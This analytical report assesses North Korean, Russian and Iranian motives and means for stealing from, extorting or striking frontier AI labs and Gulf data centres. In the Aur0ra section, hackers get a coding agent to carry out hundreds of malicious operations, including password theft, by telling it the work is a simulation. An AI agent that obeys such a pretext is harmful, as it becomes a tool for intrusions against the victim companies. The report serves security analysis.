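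A worker earning $120,000 a year has a reason not to steal until the job ends, because theft puts the salary at risk. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reports that since late October 2024 recently dismissed workers have more often threatened to publish their former employer's data or give it to a competitor. The data included source code for internal projects, which at an AI lab could contain part of the recipe for training a model.

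These workers also complicate the statistics on North Korean attacks. The TechRadar article *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026) is about people who take jobs at Western technology firms and send their salaries home, so the count in its headline apparently includes fraudulent hires as attacks. CrowdStrike, which calls the operation Famous Chollima, similarly describes it as the most active form of North Korean attack it tracks and says it doubled in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

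Whether fraudulent hires count as attacks can greatly change North Korea's share of the total. In a hypothetical example, a security firm records 100 attacks on technology companies, 45 of them North Korean, and 40 of those 45 are fraudulent hires. Without the hires, North Korea's share falls from 45% to 5 out of 60, or about 8%. The real share can't be recalculated this way because the headline figure comes with no breakdown. The figure is reasonable evidence that technology firms face many North Korean job applicants, but it is poor evidence that North Korea is behind half of the break-ins and no evidence about the theft of models.

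### Selling to a state or company

North Korean hackers have tried to sell stolen information before. In 2024 they offered data from NASA, the government of the United Arab Emirates, a Spanish healthcare group and others to Stormous, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang. The MSMT reports the offer but no price or completed sale. It also describes North Korean web developers who took personal data from their clients' databases and sold it.

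North Korea would need a different kind of customer for model weights. A ransomware gang has no use for a file of several terabytes that takes sixteen expensive chips to run. A Chinese AI company could make the best use of the weights, but it can also download good models, copy a competitor's by distillation, or hire experienced engineers, and it would risk its foreign business by dealing with North Korea. A Russian company would benefit more from the model and has less foreign business to lose, but it has less money and fewer chips.

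A government agency might be the most realistic buyer. It cares less about reputation, and it could offer something other than cash. China is North Korea's most important trading partner, and fuel, food or access to chips might be worth more to Pyongyang than another few hundred million dollars. But China has excellent hackers of its own, so it would need a reason to buy from North Korea.

The buyer would then have to check that the goods were genuine. A seller of model weights could run the model and let the buyer ask it questions, but a dishonest seller could secretly pass those questions to the lab's public service and send back the answers. Unreleased weights are easier to verify, because a model that solves problems no public model can solve is hard to fake. The buyer could also ask for a random part of the file, though that would prove little without the rest.

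Training recipes are harder to sell. A buyer can't tell whether a training method works without seeing it and trying it on a small model, and after that the buyer no longer needs to pay. The usual solutions are trust built over repeated deals or a middleman who holds the money. Neither seems impossible for North Korea, which has worked with Chinese brokers for years, but those brokers know about money rather than machine learning.

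Another problem is that the seller of a digital good keeps a copy. A buyer who pays for a six-month lead over competitors runs the risk that North Korea will sell the same file to one of them a week later. That risk lowers the price North Korea can get, even for the first sale.

The price also falls while the buyer and seller negotiate. By the previous section's estimate, an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability would have about eight months of its lead left once the thief had copied it and got it running. Two months of bargaining would use up a quarter of that and wipe out the one-month lead of a model already on sale. Recipes vary more in how long they stay useful, since one that nobody else finds could last for years.

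### Ransom

Extortion avoids most of these problems because the buyer is the victim. The lab knows what the asset is worth and can confirm a theft in minutes by comparing a sample with its own files. The hackers don't have to find a customer with chips, and they may not even need to steal the weights. Source code, embarrassing internal messages or customers' chatbot conversations might be enough, and these are smaller than the weights and probably less well guarded.

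In 2024 a North Korean group called Moonstone Sleet stole proprietary information from an American aerospace company and demanded 100 bitcoins for its return, according to the MSMT. That was roughly $4–10 million at that year's prices. Another group, Andariel, exists mainly for espionage but covers its running costs with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For such a group, an AI lab could be both an intelligence target and a source of money.

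A lab has good reason not to pay, since it would get only a promise to delete the file, and North Korea can't be trusted to keep it. US sanctions also forbid American companies from paying North Korean state hackers. But a victim could easily mistake the attack for an ordinary criminal one, because Moonstone Sleet, a North Korean group, has rented its ransomware from Qilin, a Russian-speaking criminal gang, since at least February 2025.

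A threat to publish stolen material weakens as the material ages. A lab would care a great deal about its unreleased model appearing online, but much less once it had released a better one. Customers' private conversations stay embarrassing for longer, so extortionists have another reason to prefer them to weights.

### Access, computing time and inside information

Stolen accounts are the easiest AI asset to sell. Buyers include people in countries where the labs don't offer their services, and they can check that an account works by typing in a question. But an account becomes worthless once the lab closes it, which may take days or hours. The sums are also small. Judging by the figures in the previous section, the Russian grey market for foreign AI is probably worth less than $2 million a month, so a seller who captured all of it would need more than ten months to take in $20 million.

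Stolen computing time is no better as a source of revenue. Suppose hackers secretly controlled 1,000 of a lab's chips and sold the time for $1 per chip per hour. They would make $24,000 a day and need more than two years to reach $20 million. Labs are always short of chips, so the lab would surely notice before then that 1,000 of them were running someone else's work.

Hackers can also sell access to a network and leave the theft to the buyer. The MSMT says that North Korea already profits from selling network access and exploits. A foreign intelligence service might pay well for a working login at a frontier lab, and could test it by logging in. The hackers wouldn't have to move terabytes of data out of the lab themselves, but the login would become worthless if the lab changed the password.

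Finally, the hackers could trade shares using stolen information, such as that Google was about to release a much better model or that a lab was about to cancel a large chip order. As with cryptocurrency theft, they wouldn't have to find a buyer for the information. They would need brokerage accounts in other people's names, which North Korea is good at arranging, and they would have to guess correctly how the market would react. They would also have to trade before the information became public, and large bets just before an announcement attract investigators, so the profits from one intrusion would probably be modest by TraderTraitor's standards.

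### A break-even estimate

A simple calculation shows how much a stolen model would have to fetch before it made sense to send hackers after it instead of an exchange. Suppose a raid on an exchange has a 20% chance of netting $100 million. It is worth 0.20 × $100 million = $20 million on average. Suppose that an attempt to steal weights has a 2% chance of success, and that the thieves then have a 30% chance of finding a buyer. The price P must satisfy:

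0.02 × 0.30 × P = $20 million, so P = $3.3 billion.

These inputs are guesses, but the $100 million has some support. The MSMT attributes ten thefts in 2024 to TraderTraitor, totaling about $1 billion, or an average of $100 million each before laundering costs. The other 21 North Korean thefts that year averaged only $9 million, so the estimate describes the best team rather than a typical one. The 20% is harder to defend because nobody publishes a list of failed attempts.

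A price of $3.3 billion would nearly equal North Korea's entire foreign-currency income in 2024. A Chinese company could instead spend that money on hiring engineers and renting chips for years, which would give it something more lasting than one ageing model. The table shows how the required price changes under other assumptions.

| Scenario | Average value of a crypto raid | Chance of stealing the asset | Chance of payment | Price needed |
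|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $20 million | 2% | 30% | $3.3 billion |
| A buyer orders the theft in advance | $20 million | 2% | 90% | $1.1 billion |
| An insider helps | $20 million | 10% | 30% | $670 million |
| Exchanges improve their security, so a raid works 2% of the time | $2 million | 2% | 30% | $330 million |
| Extortion using code and customer data | $20 million | 20% | 50% | $200 million |
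| A 20% chance of netting $2 billion from an exchange | $400 million | 2% | 30% | $67 billion |

Extortion lowers the required price the most, because it raises both the chance of getting something valuable and the chance that somebody pays. A frontier lab could afford $200 million, but this is at least twenty times what Moonstone Sleet demanded from the aerospace company. At $10 million, the same attempt would be worth only $1 million on average, far less than a raid on an exchange. If TraderTraitor thinks it has a reasonable chance of repeating even part of its success in the Binance theft, it has almost no financial reason to spend time on AI labs.

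Extorting or stealing from an AI company becomes more worthwhile when North Korean hackers already have access to its systems. A remote worker's salary has already covered the cost of getting in, and the worker may have no way to take part in a theft from Binance. North Korean hackers also attack the free software that programmers build into their products. Greig notes that Google linked North Korea to the March 2026 compromise of axios, a very popular JavaScript package. An attack like that can give the hackers access to an AI company's systems even if they were looking for cryptocurrency wallets. Their alternative to demanding a ransom or selling a login would then be to leave with nothing, so a few million dollars would be enough to make it worthwhile.

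## Russia: state espionage and its ties to criminal hackers

Russia's government earns foreign currency from oil, gas and other exports, so it doesn't need to rob AI labs for money. Its intelligence services would more likely break in to learn secrets, help the armed forces, get better hacking tools or do damage. Russia is also home to many criminal hackers whom the authorities mostly leave alone. A gang could steal a lab's files for ransom, and the state could still obtain them.

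### What Russia might want from a lab

Western governments are customers of the labs, and an official's conversations with a chatbot could show a spy agency what that official is working on. Russia could exploit those conversations without AI chips, using only people who can read English. The FSB has sought this kind of material before. In the Yahoo case described below, prosecutors say its officers read the private email of American officials and targeted employees of other internet companies whose networks they hoped to enter. But there is no public evidence that Russia has tried to steal officials' conversations with an AI model. Governments also tend to keep their most secret work on closed networks, so a break-in at a lab would mostly yield less sensitive material.

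Russia's 1996 law on foreign intelligence lists support for the country's scientific and technical progress among the purposes of intelligence work, and the SVR targeted vaccine research in 2020. The armed forces are an obvious customer for AI. In April 2026 Putin held a Kremlin meeting on linking AI to national defence, according to the Russian news site www1.ru (2026), which cites the Kremlin press service. However, he asked for models that Russians had developed and trained from start to finish, without foreign code libraries. Much of the AI an army wants also has little to do with frontier labs. For example, software that helps a small drone recognise a tank has to run on a cheap chip, which a model with 2 trillion parameters can't do.

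Russia's strongest reason to steal weights is probably to get a better hacking tool, because its experienced espionage services would get more out of an unreleased model than a group like Kimsuky would. For less demanding work, they can use a lab's publicly available models, as the SVR's Midnight Blizzard has already done with Anthropic's Claude.

The GRU stole and published Democratic Party emails in 2016, and in 2017 its Sandworm group released NotPetya, malware that crippled companies around the world. If it wanted to hurt an AI lab, it would probably prefer leaking the lab's internal messages to disrupting its systems. An outage might last days and invite retaliation, while messages about a model's dangers or political slant could damage the lab's reputation for years. This is an inference from how the GRU has treated other victims, as no operation of this kind by the GRU against a frontier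 lab is publicly known.

### What Putin says about foreign AI

Putin talks about AI mainly as a problem of dependence on foreign technology. In October 2025 he warned that copying Western technology would lead to "technological and ideological dependence", according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The next month, at an annual AI conference run by Sber, he called for a national task force on home-grown models (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). He told the same audience that language models can influence how people see the world, according to *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*, published by the state news agency TASS.

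Putin returned to the subject at the 2026 conference. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, he said Russia must not end up again in a situation where someone presses a button and everything stops working. He also recalled saying about ten years earlier that whichever country led in AI would rule the world, but said that having the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. If he believes that, Russia has less reason to steal a frontier model. But one would also expect the leader of a country that has fallen behind to say this.

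None of this rules out theft. The button is a danger of using someone else's service, and a stolen model on a Russian server wouldn't have one. The model would still come with the foreign values Putin objects to, and Russian engineers could only partly train them out. A stolen training recipe would suit his stated aims better, because Sber or Yandex could use it to train a model on Russian text and present it as Russian.

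Public speeches are weak evidence about espionage. A president planning espionage would not announce it, and Sber, which hosted the conference, has a commercial interest in promoting Russian models.

### How the state deals with criminal hackers

The American security firm Recorded Future has studied the ties between the Russian state and criminal hackers since 2021, when *Dark Covenant* described them as well established but diffuse, resting on spoken and unspoken agreements. The ties have no single chain of command, and range from officers ignoring the hackers' crimes to officers giving them assignments.

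The loosest arrangement is tolerance. Gangs avoid victims in Russia and other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, and the police mostly leave them alone in return. According to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0*, some ransomware operators now also forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. Criminals probably pay security officers for protection as well. Tolerance doesn't give the state any stolen files, but it gives officers leverage, because a gang that refuses a favour could lose its protection.

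An officer can also recruit a hacker by threatening prosecution. Hackers with foreign arrest warrants are especially easy to pressure because they can't safely leave Russia. Once the two have a working relationship, the officer can task the hacker directly by assigning a particular target or asking for a type of information, which makes the hacker close to an unofficial employee.

Finally, the state can buy what it wants, such as a working login or a set of stolen documents. The seller doesn't have to be loyal to Russia or live there.

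### The Yahoo breach

The Yahoo case combined most of these arrangements. In March 2017, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* announced charges against two FSB officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, and two hackers, Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov. Its details are allegations, although Baratov later pleaded guilty and received a five-year prison sentence. The other three were in Russia, out of reach of American courts.

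American grand juries had already indicted Belan in 2012 and 2013 over attacks on online retailers. Police in a European country arrested him in June 2013, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. Russia received an Interpol request to detain him, but Dokuchaev and Sushchin put him to work instead. Dokuchaev belonged to the FSB's Centre 18, which was also the FBI's point of contact in Moscow on cybercrime.

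The group got into Yahoo's network through employees' accounts. In November and December 2014, Belan copied at least part of the company's user database, which held names, phone numbers and recovery email addresses, along with the data needed to forge login cookies for more than 500 million accounts. A login cookie is a small file that a website stores in a user's browser to keep the user signed in, so a forged one let the hackers open a mailbox without knowing its password. Belan also got into the tool that Yahoo's staff used to manage accounts, which helped the group find its targets.

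They broke into at least 6,500 accounts. Some belonged to people of obvious interest to Russian intelligence, such as journalists, Russian and American officials, and employees of a Russian cybersecurity company. Others belonged to staff at American financial firms, a Swiss bitcoin business and an American airline.

The officers asked Baratov, a 22-year-old living in Canada, to break into more than 80 accounts that targets held with other email services. They paid him a commission for the passwords he delivered.

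Belan made money on the side by searching Yahoo mailboxes for credit card and gift card numbers, redirecting some of Yahoo's search traffic to earn commissions, and taking the contacts from more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign. The officers helped him by passing on confidential information about how the FSB investigates hackers. The group lost its access to Yahoo's network in September 2016 but kept using the stolen data until at least December.

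The charges included economic espionage because the stolen material contained Yahoo's trade secrets, including the source code for generating cookies. The FSB used this code to read people's email, and nothing suggests that it wanted to build an email service. An intelligence service might similarly want an AI lab's source code to reach customers' conversations, even if no Russian company could use the code to build a model.

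### Evil Corp

Evil Corp was a Moscow gang built around the family of its leader, Maksim Yakubets. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp, the Russia-Based Cybercriminal Group Behind Dridex Malware* (December 2019), the gang used its malware to collect logins from hundreds of banks in more than 40 countries and steal over $100 million. The U.S. government offered up to $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's capture or conviction.

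American officials also accused Yakubets of working for the FSB. By 2017 his assignments included hacking to obtain confidential documents, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Kharon's *Russian 'Evil Corp' Sanctioned by U.S., Two Members Charged* notes that in April 2018 he was applying for a licence to handle Russian classified information, which suggests that his ties to the state went beyond paying bribes.

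Britain's National Crime Agency said in *Evil Corp* (2024) that Russian intelligence had tasked the gang with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies before 2019. Yakubets built, or tried to build, relationships with officers of the FSB, SVR and GRU. His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB officer, helped him make many of these contacts. After the 2019 sanctions, Benderskiy arranged security for senior members and used his influence to keep the Russian authorities from pursuing them.

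The published findings don't identify any victim of Evil Corp's work for the state or any document the gang delivered, so it is hard to tell how useful the gang was. The British agency also treats Evil Corp as exceptional because its relationship with the state went far beyond the usual protection and payoffs, so its case is not good evidence that the average ransomware crew has similar ties.

Evil Corp's later history also shows why a gang might want to avoid ties to the state. The sanctions made it illegal for American victims to pay the group. Evil Corp abandoned its best-known malware, switched from one brand of ransomware to another to hide its involvement, and lost much of its standing among other criminals.

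### Whether the ties still hold

In May 2024, European and American police began Operation Endgame, a campaign against ransomware gangs and the businesses that supply them. Russia's response suggests that its protection of criminal hackers now depends heavily on who they are.

That September, Western authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex and two other money-laundering services run by a Russian, Sergey Ivanov. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of roubles worth $16 million. Recorded Future doubts that investigators could have prepared such a large operation in a week, and thinks they had been watching for some time and acted when foreign pressure made the business inconvenient.

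The leaders of Conti, a ransomware gang that grew out of the Trickbot malware group, have fared much better. German police identified Vitalii Kovalev as Conti's leader and put him on the EU's most-wanted list, but Recorded Future had seen no sign of Russian action against him. The British agency says he, too, had a relationship with Russian intelligence. However, Russian media reported the arrest of another Trickbot member, Fyodor Andreev, in July 2024, so not every member seems to be protected.

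Conti is also the closest thing to a precedent for a gang passing an AI lab's secrets to the Russian government. Its leaked chats describe a July 2020 break-in at Academi, the American private military company once called Blackwater. Recorded Future couldn't determine whether an officer had ordered the attack or the hackers had acted out of patriotism, but the Russian government seems to have received files stolen in it. Another member, known as Professor, knew that his SVR contacts wanted information about COVID-19. He also supplied a list for the GRU to look at.

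Recorded Future concludes that Russia shelters hackers who supply intelligence and sacrifices those who only handle money. This fits the cases, but there are few of them, and bribes or rivalry between Russian agencies could produce the same pattern. Gang members also have reason to boast to each other about friends in the FSB. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that some criminals still had useful connections to the state in 2025, that the war in Ukraine had strengthened some of those connections, and that nobody could count on such connections.

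### Aur0ra and the limits of language as evidence

In August 2026, security researchers described a newer gang, Aur0ra, that used a commercial AI tool in its break-ins. The Israeli firm Gambit Security had found one of the gang's servers exposed to the internet. The server held 28 chat sessions, dating from 8 April to 21 May, with Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX. The hackers told Cursor's AI agent that the work was part of a simulation, and the agent then carried out hundreds of malicious operations, such as stealing passwords. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model well behind the frontier by then.

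Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) reports at least seven victims of these AI-assisted attacks and identifies six, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German manufacturer of garage doors and a title insurance company in Louisiana. OODAloop counts ten victim networks in which the agent operated. Reuters couldn't establish how much the AI had contributed. The operator also had many conventional tools, including attack code for at least a dozen known flaws, most of it copied unchanged from public sources.

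CloudSEK (2026), a Singapore-based firm that examined the same server, is highly confident that the operator spoke Russian. The attack plans, notes and documentation were all in Russian. Over three months, the target lists contained no address in any CIS country.

That doesn't show that the Russian state was involved. Millions of people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus and Israel also speak Russian. Avoiding CIS targets suggests that the operator wanted to avoid trouble with the police there, as one would expect of a gang that the state tolerates but has no other link to. The choice of victims also looks commercial, since an intelligence officer would have little interest in garage doors. CloudSEK, which traced ransom payments through a laundering network, calls the operator opportunistic and doesn't claim that a state directed it.

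Aur0ra is also a case of misuse, since the gang used Cursor and Claude as a customer. Nobody has reported that it broke into the companies that make them.

### If a gang broke into an AI lab

If a gang like Aur0ra got into a frontier lab, looking for files to hold to ransom, and found something Russian intelligence would want, the state might buy the material or demand it. Most of these steps have happened in real cases, but no publicly known case includes all of them, and none of the victims discussed here was a frontier lab.

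| Step | Closest precedent | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A gang breaks in for ransom | Attacks by Conti, Evil Corp and Aur0ra on ordinary companies | Whether the same methods would work on a frontier lab |
| The gang realises the state would want the files | A Conti member knew that the SVR wanted information on COVID-19 | Whether any officer has asked a gang for AI secrets |
| A member contacts an officer | Yakubets and senior members of Conti had such contacts | Whether newer gangs have them |
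| The state receives the files | The Yahoo database and, apparently, Academi's files | Whether a gang would hand over weights or recipes |
| The state pays | Baratov's commissions for passwords | Whether it would pay a large sum for a model |
| The state uses the files | The FSB read Yahoo users' mail | Whether it would run a stolen model or give a recipe to a Russian company |

Customer conversations are the most likely asset to pass from criminals to the Russian state, because gangs already steal personal data for extortion and the FSB has shown that it can use such data. Source code could plausibly follow the same route. A training recipe might be in the same set of files, but a criminal would have to recognise it or hand over everything for someone else to search.

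Criminal hackers are less likely to steal model weights. The Aur0ra operator copied victims' files in compressed archives of 50 gigabytes each. At that size, the 2,000-gigabyte model assumed earlier would take 40 archives, since weights hardly shrink when compressed. A patient gang could copy that much if nobody was watching, but it would first have to reach the servers that hold the weights.

A gang could also sell the state a working login to the lab's internal network, much as Baratov sold passwords for individual email accounts to the FSB.

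The state might not have to pay for stolen files. When a victim refuses to pay a ransom, gangs usually publish the data on a website, where anyone, including Russian intelligence, can download it. In the fastest Aur0ra case, the victim appeared on the gang's site barely two weeks after the break-in.

### Quick money and trusted hackers

The main reason to doubt this scenario is that gangs want money quickly. The British agency says most cybercrime is financially motivated, and Aur0ra moved from intrusion to extortion within a couple of months at most. A gang negotiating with a rich AI company has little reason to spend weeks looking for an intelligence officer who understands machine learning. A known link to the Russian state could also bring sanctions that make it illegal for victims to pay the gang, as happened to Evil Corp.

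A gang can give an intelligence officer a copy of the stolen files and still extort the lab, much as Belan served the FSB while robbing Yahoo's users. Handing over a copy takes almost no effort and might protect the gang for years, so gangs with a contact in one of the services would have a good reason to offer it, even if the officer paid nothing.

A bigger obstacle is that the services prefer to use hackers they can supervise for sensitive targets. The National Crime Agency announced in December 2023 that Centre 18, Dokuchaev's old unit, was responsible for espionage against British parliamentarians by a group called Star Blizzard, which British intelligence considers almost certainly subordinate to the unit. The SVR likewise has Midnight Blizzard.

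Even these operations use some outside help. Andrey Korinets, an IT worker in the northern Russian city of Syktyvkar, used false names to register at least 39 web domains for the FSB's phishing emails, according to the U.S. Treasury's *United States and the United Kingdom Sanction Members of Russian State Intelligence-Sponsored Advanced Persistent Threat Group* (2023). This was a supporting job, far more limited than having a criminal gang attack the target itself.

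Criminals are also bad at keeping secrets. Conti's internal chats leaked, Aur0ra left its server open to the internet, and Belan's spam and search fraud gave Yahoo extra chances to notice him. A ransom demand is worse, because it reveals the break-in. The lab would then change its passwords, search its network and probably find any other intruders. If the SVR already had undetected access to a frontier lab, it would have good reason to keep the gangs out.

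## Iran: disruption, coercion and espionage

Iran's clearest motive for attacking the AI industry is to make a war more expensive for the United States and its allies, since it can't defeat the United States militarily. Iranian officials have stated this motive openly, and Iranian forces have already hit commercial data centres, whereas Russian or North Korean plans against AI labs are largely inferred.

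American companies have built data centres in the Gulf states and are building much larger ones for AI. Iran targets sites there largely because its drones and missiles can reach all of them but can't reach Texas or California. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, sees these sites as a new source of economic pressure for Iran, which has long relied on its position beside the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil.

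### Nine months of strikes and threats

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, also suffered damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes the strikes as apparently the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a war.

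It is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. Fars, an Iranian news agency, called it a deliberate strike meant to identify how such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon said a drone had landed nearby, according to Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026), while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the incident to debris from a downed drone. Iran may have claimed credit for an accident. The UAE strikes look deliberate, since Amazon confirmed direct hits on two sites. The Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

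Kahn reports that American forces use AWS to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claims, and it is unclear whether the strikes interrupted any military computing.

About a month after the first strikes, the Guard widened its threats to other companies. It declared that sites in the region connected to 18 American technology firms, including Microsoft, Oracle, Intel and Cisco, were legitimate targets, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). Help Net Security also lists Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among the companies Iran named.

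In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is a partner in the project, so this was a direct threat to a frontier lab's future computing power. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not then public. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), two people familiar with the matter later confirmed that the site was near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops.

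Iran did not carry out this threat. A ceasefire was in effect by the end of April, so it is hard to know what Iran would have done if the fighting had continued.

In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but it collapsed within days. By October talks had stalled again. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former Guard commander, then threatened "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if intense fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Iran's state-run Press TV broadcast an interview with him on the same theme, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026).

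Rezaei went further in an interview with CNN published on 30 November, saying that if President Trump resumed the war, Iran would target the data centres that American companies are building in the Middle East. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying this would cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that he predicted a crisis worse than the 1929 crash.

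Iran's stated reasons had changed by November. In March the Guard complained that Amazon helped the US military, but in November Rezaei talked about the savings of American families. *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the state outlet Press TV, makes a similar economic argument, describing a threat to billions of dollars in investment. Iran is under economic pressure itself. In Press TV's *Iran’s top security official warns US of ‘greatest economic crisis’* (2026), the threat appears alongside a promise to break the American naval blockade.

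### What the attacks did to Amazon

The March strikes damaged buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. About 60 AWS services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The outages affected banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software across the region. Later that month, nearby drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). On 30 April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

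AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres that are physically separate but no more than 100 kilometres apart. If one zone fails, the others can take over. This arrangement protects well against a fire or a power cut, but an enemy with enough drones can hit several zones.

In September AWS told customers that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what the system was designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A single drone landing near one building could hardly have caused such widespread damage, so later attacks probably contributed.

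The effects outside the region were small. Chan contrasts the local outages with earlier software faults that disrupted AWS services around the world. By September most customers had moved their operations to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Haranas reports that Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

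Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The original plan was for a single 26-square-kilometre site.

In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising this plan because of the war. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Other likely measures included drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. The first gigawatt would go ahead at the existing site with more protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026.

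All six people spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review, which does not contradict their accounts.

Spreading the campus across several sites would limit the damage from any one attack. If the UAE built ten equal sites, losing one would remove 500 megawatts instead of up to 5 gigawatts. But every site would need its own power supply, guards and air defences. Training a large model across distant sites is also harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly, so a scattered campus would suit a lab better for answering customers' questions than for training its next model.

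If the Reuters account is right, Iran has already made the project more complicated, and probably more expensive, without hitting it. The April video was not the only cause, since Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at Gulf states in response to the American and Israeli strikes.

### What Iran gains by threatening

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats meant to prevent an action from threats meant to force one. Rezaei's threat is mainly meant to prevent the United States from resuming the war. Iran gives up very little by making it, and if the United States holds back, Iran never has to show that it could carry it out.

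A data centre is more useful to Iran for coercion while it is intact, because Iran can still threaten to attack it. Iran's leverage also grows as construction advances, because most of the money in an AI data centre goes into the chips, which arrive late in the project. An attack on a half-built hall would therefore destroy much less value than an attack a year later.

Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that the threat was also meant to make Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha lobby Washington against another American attack, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (2026). These governments have spent years presenting their countries as safe places to invest, so they have more to lose from a strike on a Gulf data centre than most Americans do.

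The threat of attack can also influence investors. Suppose they believe there is a 5% chance each year of a strike that destroys half of a $30 billion cluster. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $30 billion = $750 million a year, or 2.5% of the investment. Somebody has to bear that cost through insurance, air defences or lower profits. It would make a marginal project unattractive, but probably wouldn't stop one that two governments badly want.

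Companies' statements and actions since March fit this. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June did not expect major companies to abandon the Gulf. In September, Microsoft promised to invest more than $10 billion in AI infrastructure in the Middle East by 2030, according to Global Times.

The threat is credible in that Iran has already hit data centres in the UAE and knows where Stargate is. Data centres are also large, hard to hide and easy to disable, since destroying some of a centre's outdoor cooling units can shut it down. But Stephen N R notes that Gulf air defences have intercepted Iranian attacks, and that hitting more civilian sites could widen the war and further damage Iran's relations with its neighbours.

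Rezaei's prediction of a crash worse than 1929 is much less credible. The first phase of Stargate UAE costs about as much as Amazon plans to spend in seven weeks of 2026. The damage would reach "every American family" only if investors panicked and sold technology shares on a scale far beyond the value of the property lost. Amazon's data centres had already burned in March, and nothing like the crash he describes followed.

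There is no good evidence that the threat has restrained Washington. Trump said on 29 November that there should be no new attack on Iran until Israel had a stable government, according to Global Times. That explanation doesn't involve data centres, though he would have little reason to admit that an Iranian threat had worked.

### What a strike would do to a lab

The effect on a frontier lab depends on what the building is for.

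| Site | Example | What a successful strike could destroy | What the lab would still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud site serving customers | AWS in Bahrain and the UAE | Local service, and data with no copy elsewhere | Its models, and service from other regions |
| AI site under construction | Stargate UAE | Buildings, installed chips and planned capacity | Its models and current capacity |
| Site that trains models or stores weights | Labs' main sites in the United States | Chips, computing time and perhaps recent training progress | Copies of the weights kept elsewhere |

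Bombing a data centre doesn't give Iran a copy of anything in it, and is unlikely to destroy a model. A lab that serves customers from many data centres has copies of its weights in many places. During training, engineers regularly save the unfinished model, so a lab that stores those copies at another site might lose only hours or days of work. Finding enough chips to continue training would be a bigger problem.

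Labs have much of their capacity at large American sites, beyond the range of Iran's missiles. Help Net Security, drawing on work by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, puts Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana at about 751 megawatts and OpenAI and Oracle's site in Texas at about 295. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would equal roughly two-thirds of the Texas figure. Losing them would slow OpenAI's growth without stopping its work, though losing the full gigawatt would be much more serious.

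Iran would need saboteurs or hackers to disrupt a site in the United States. France accuses the Revolutionary Guard of a cyberattack in October 2026 that disabled refrigeration at hundreds of supermarkets. Iran denies the accusation. In July American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind an attack on more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, though i24NEWS notes that the finding was preliminary.

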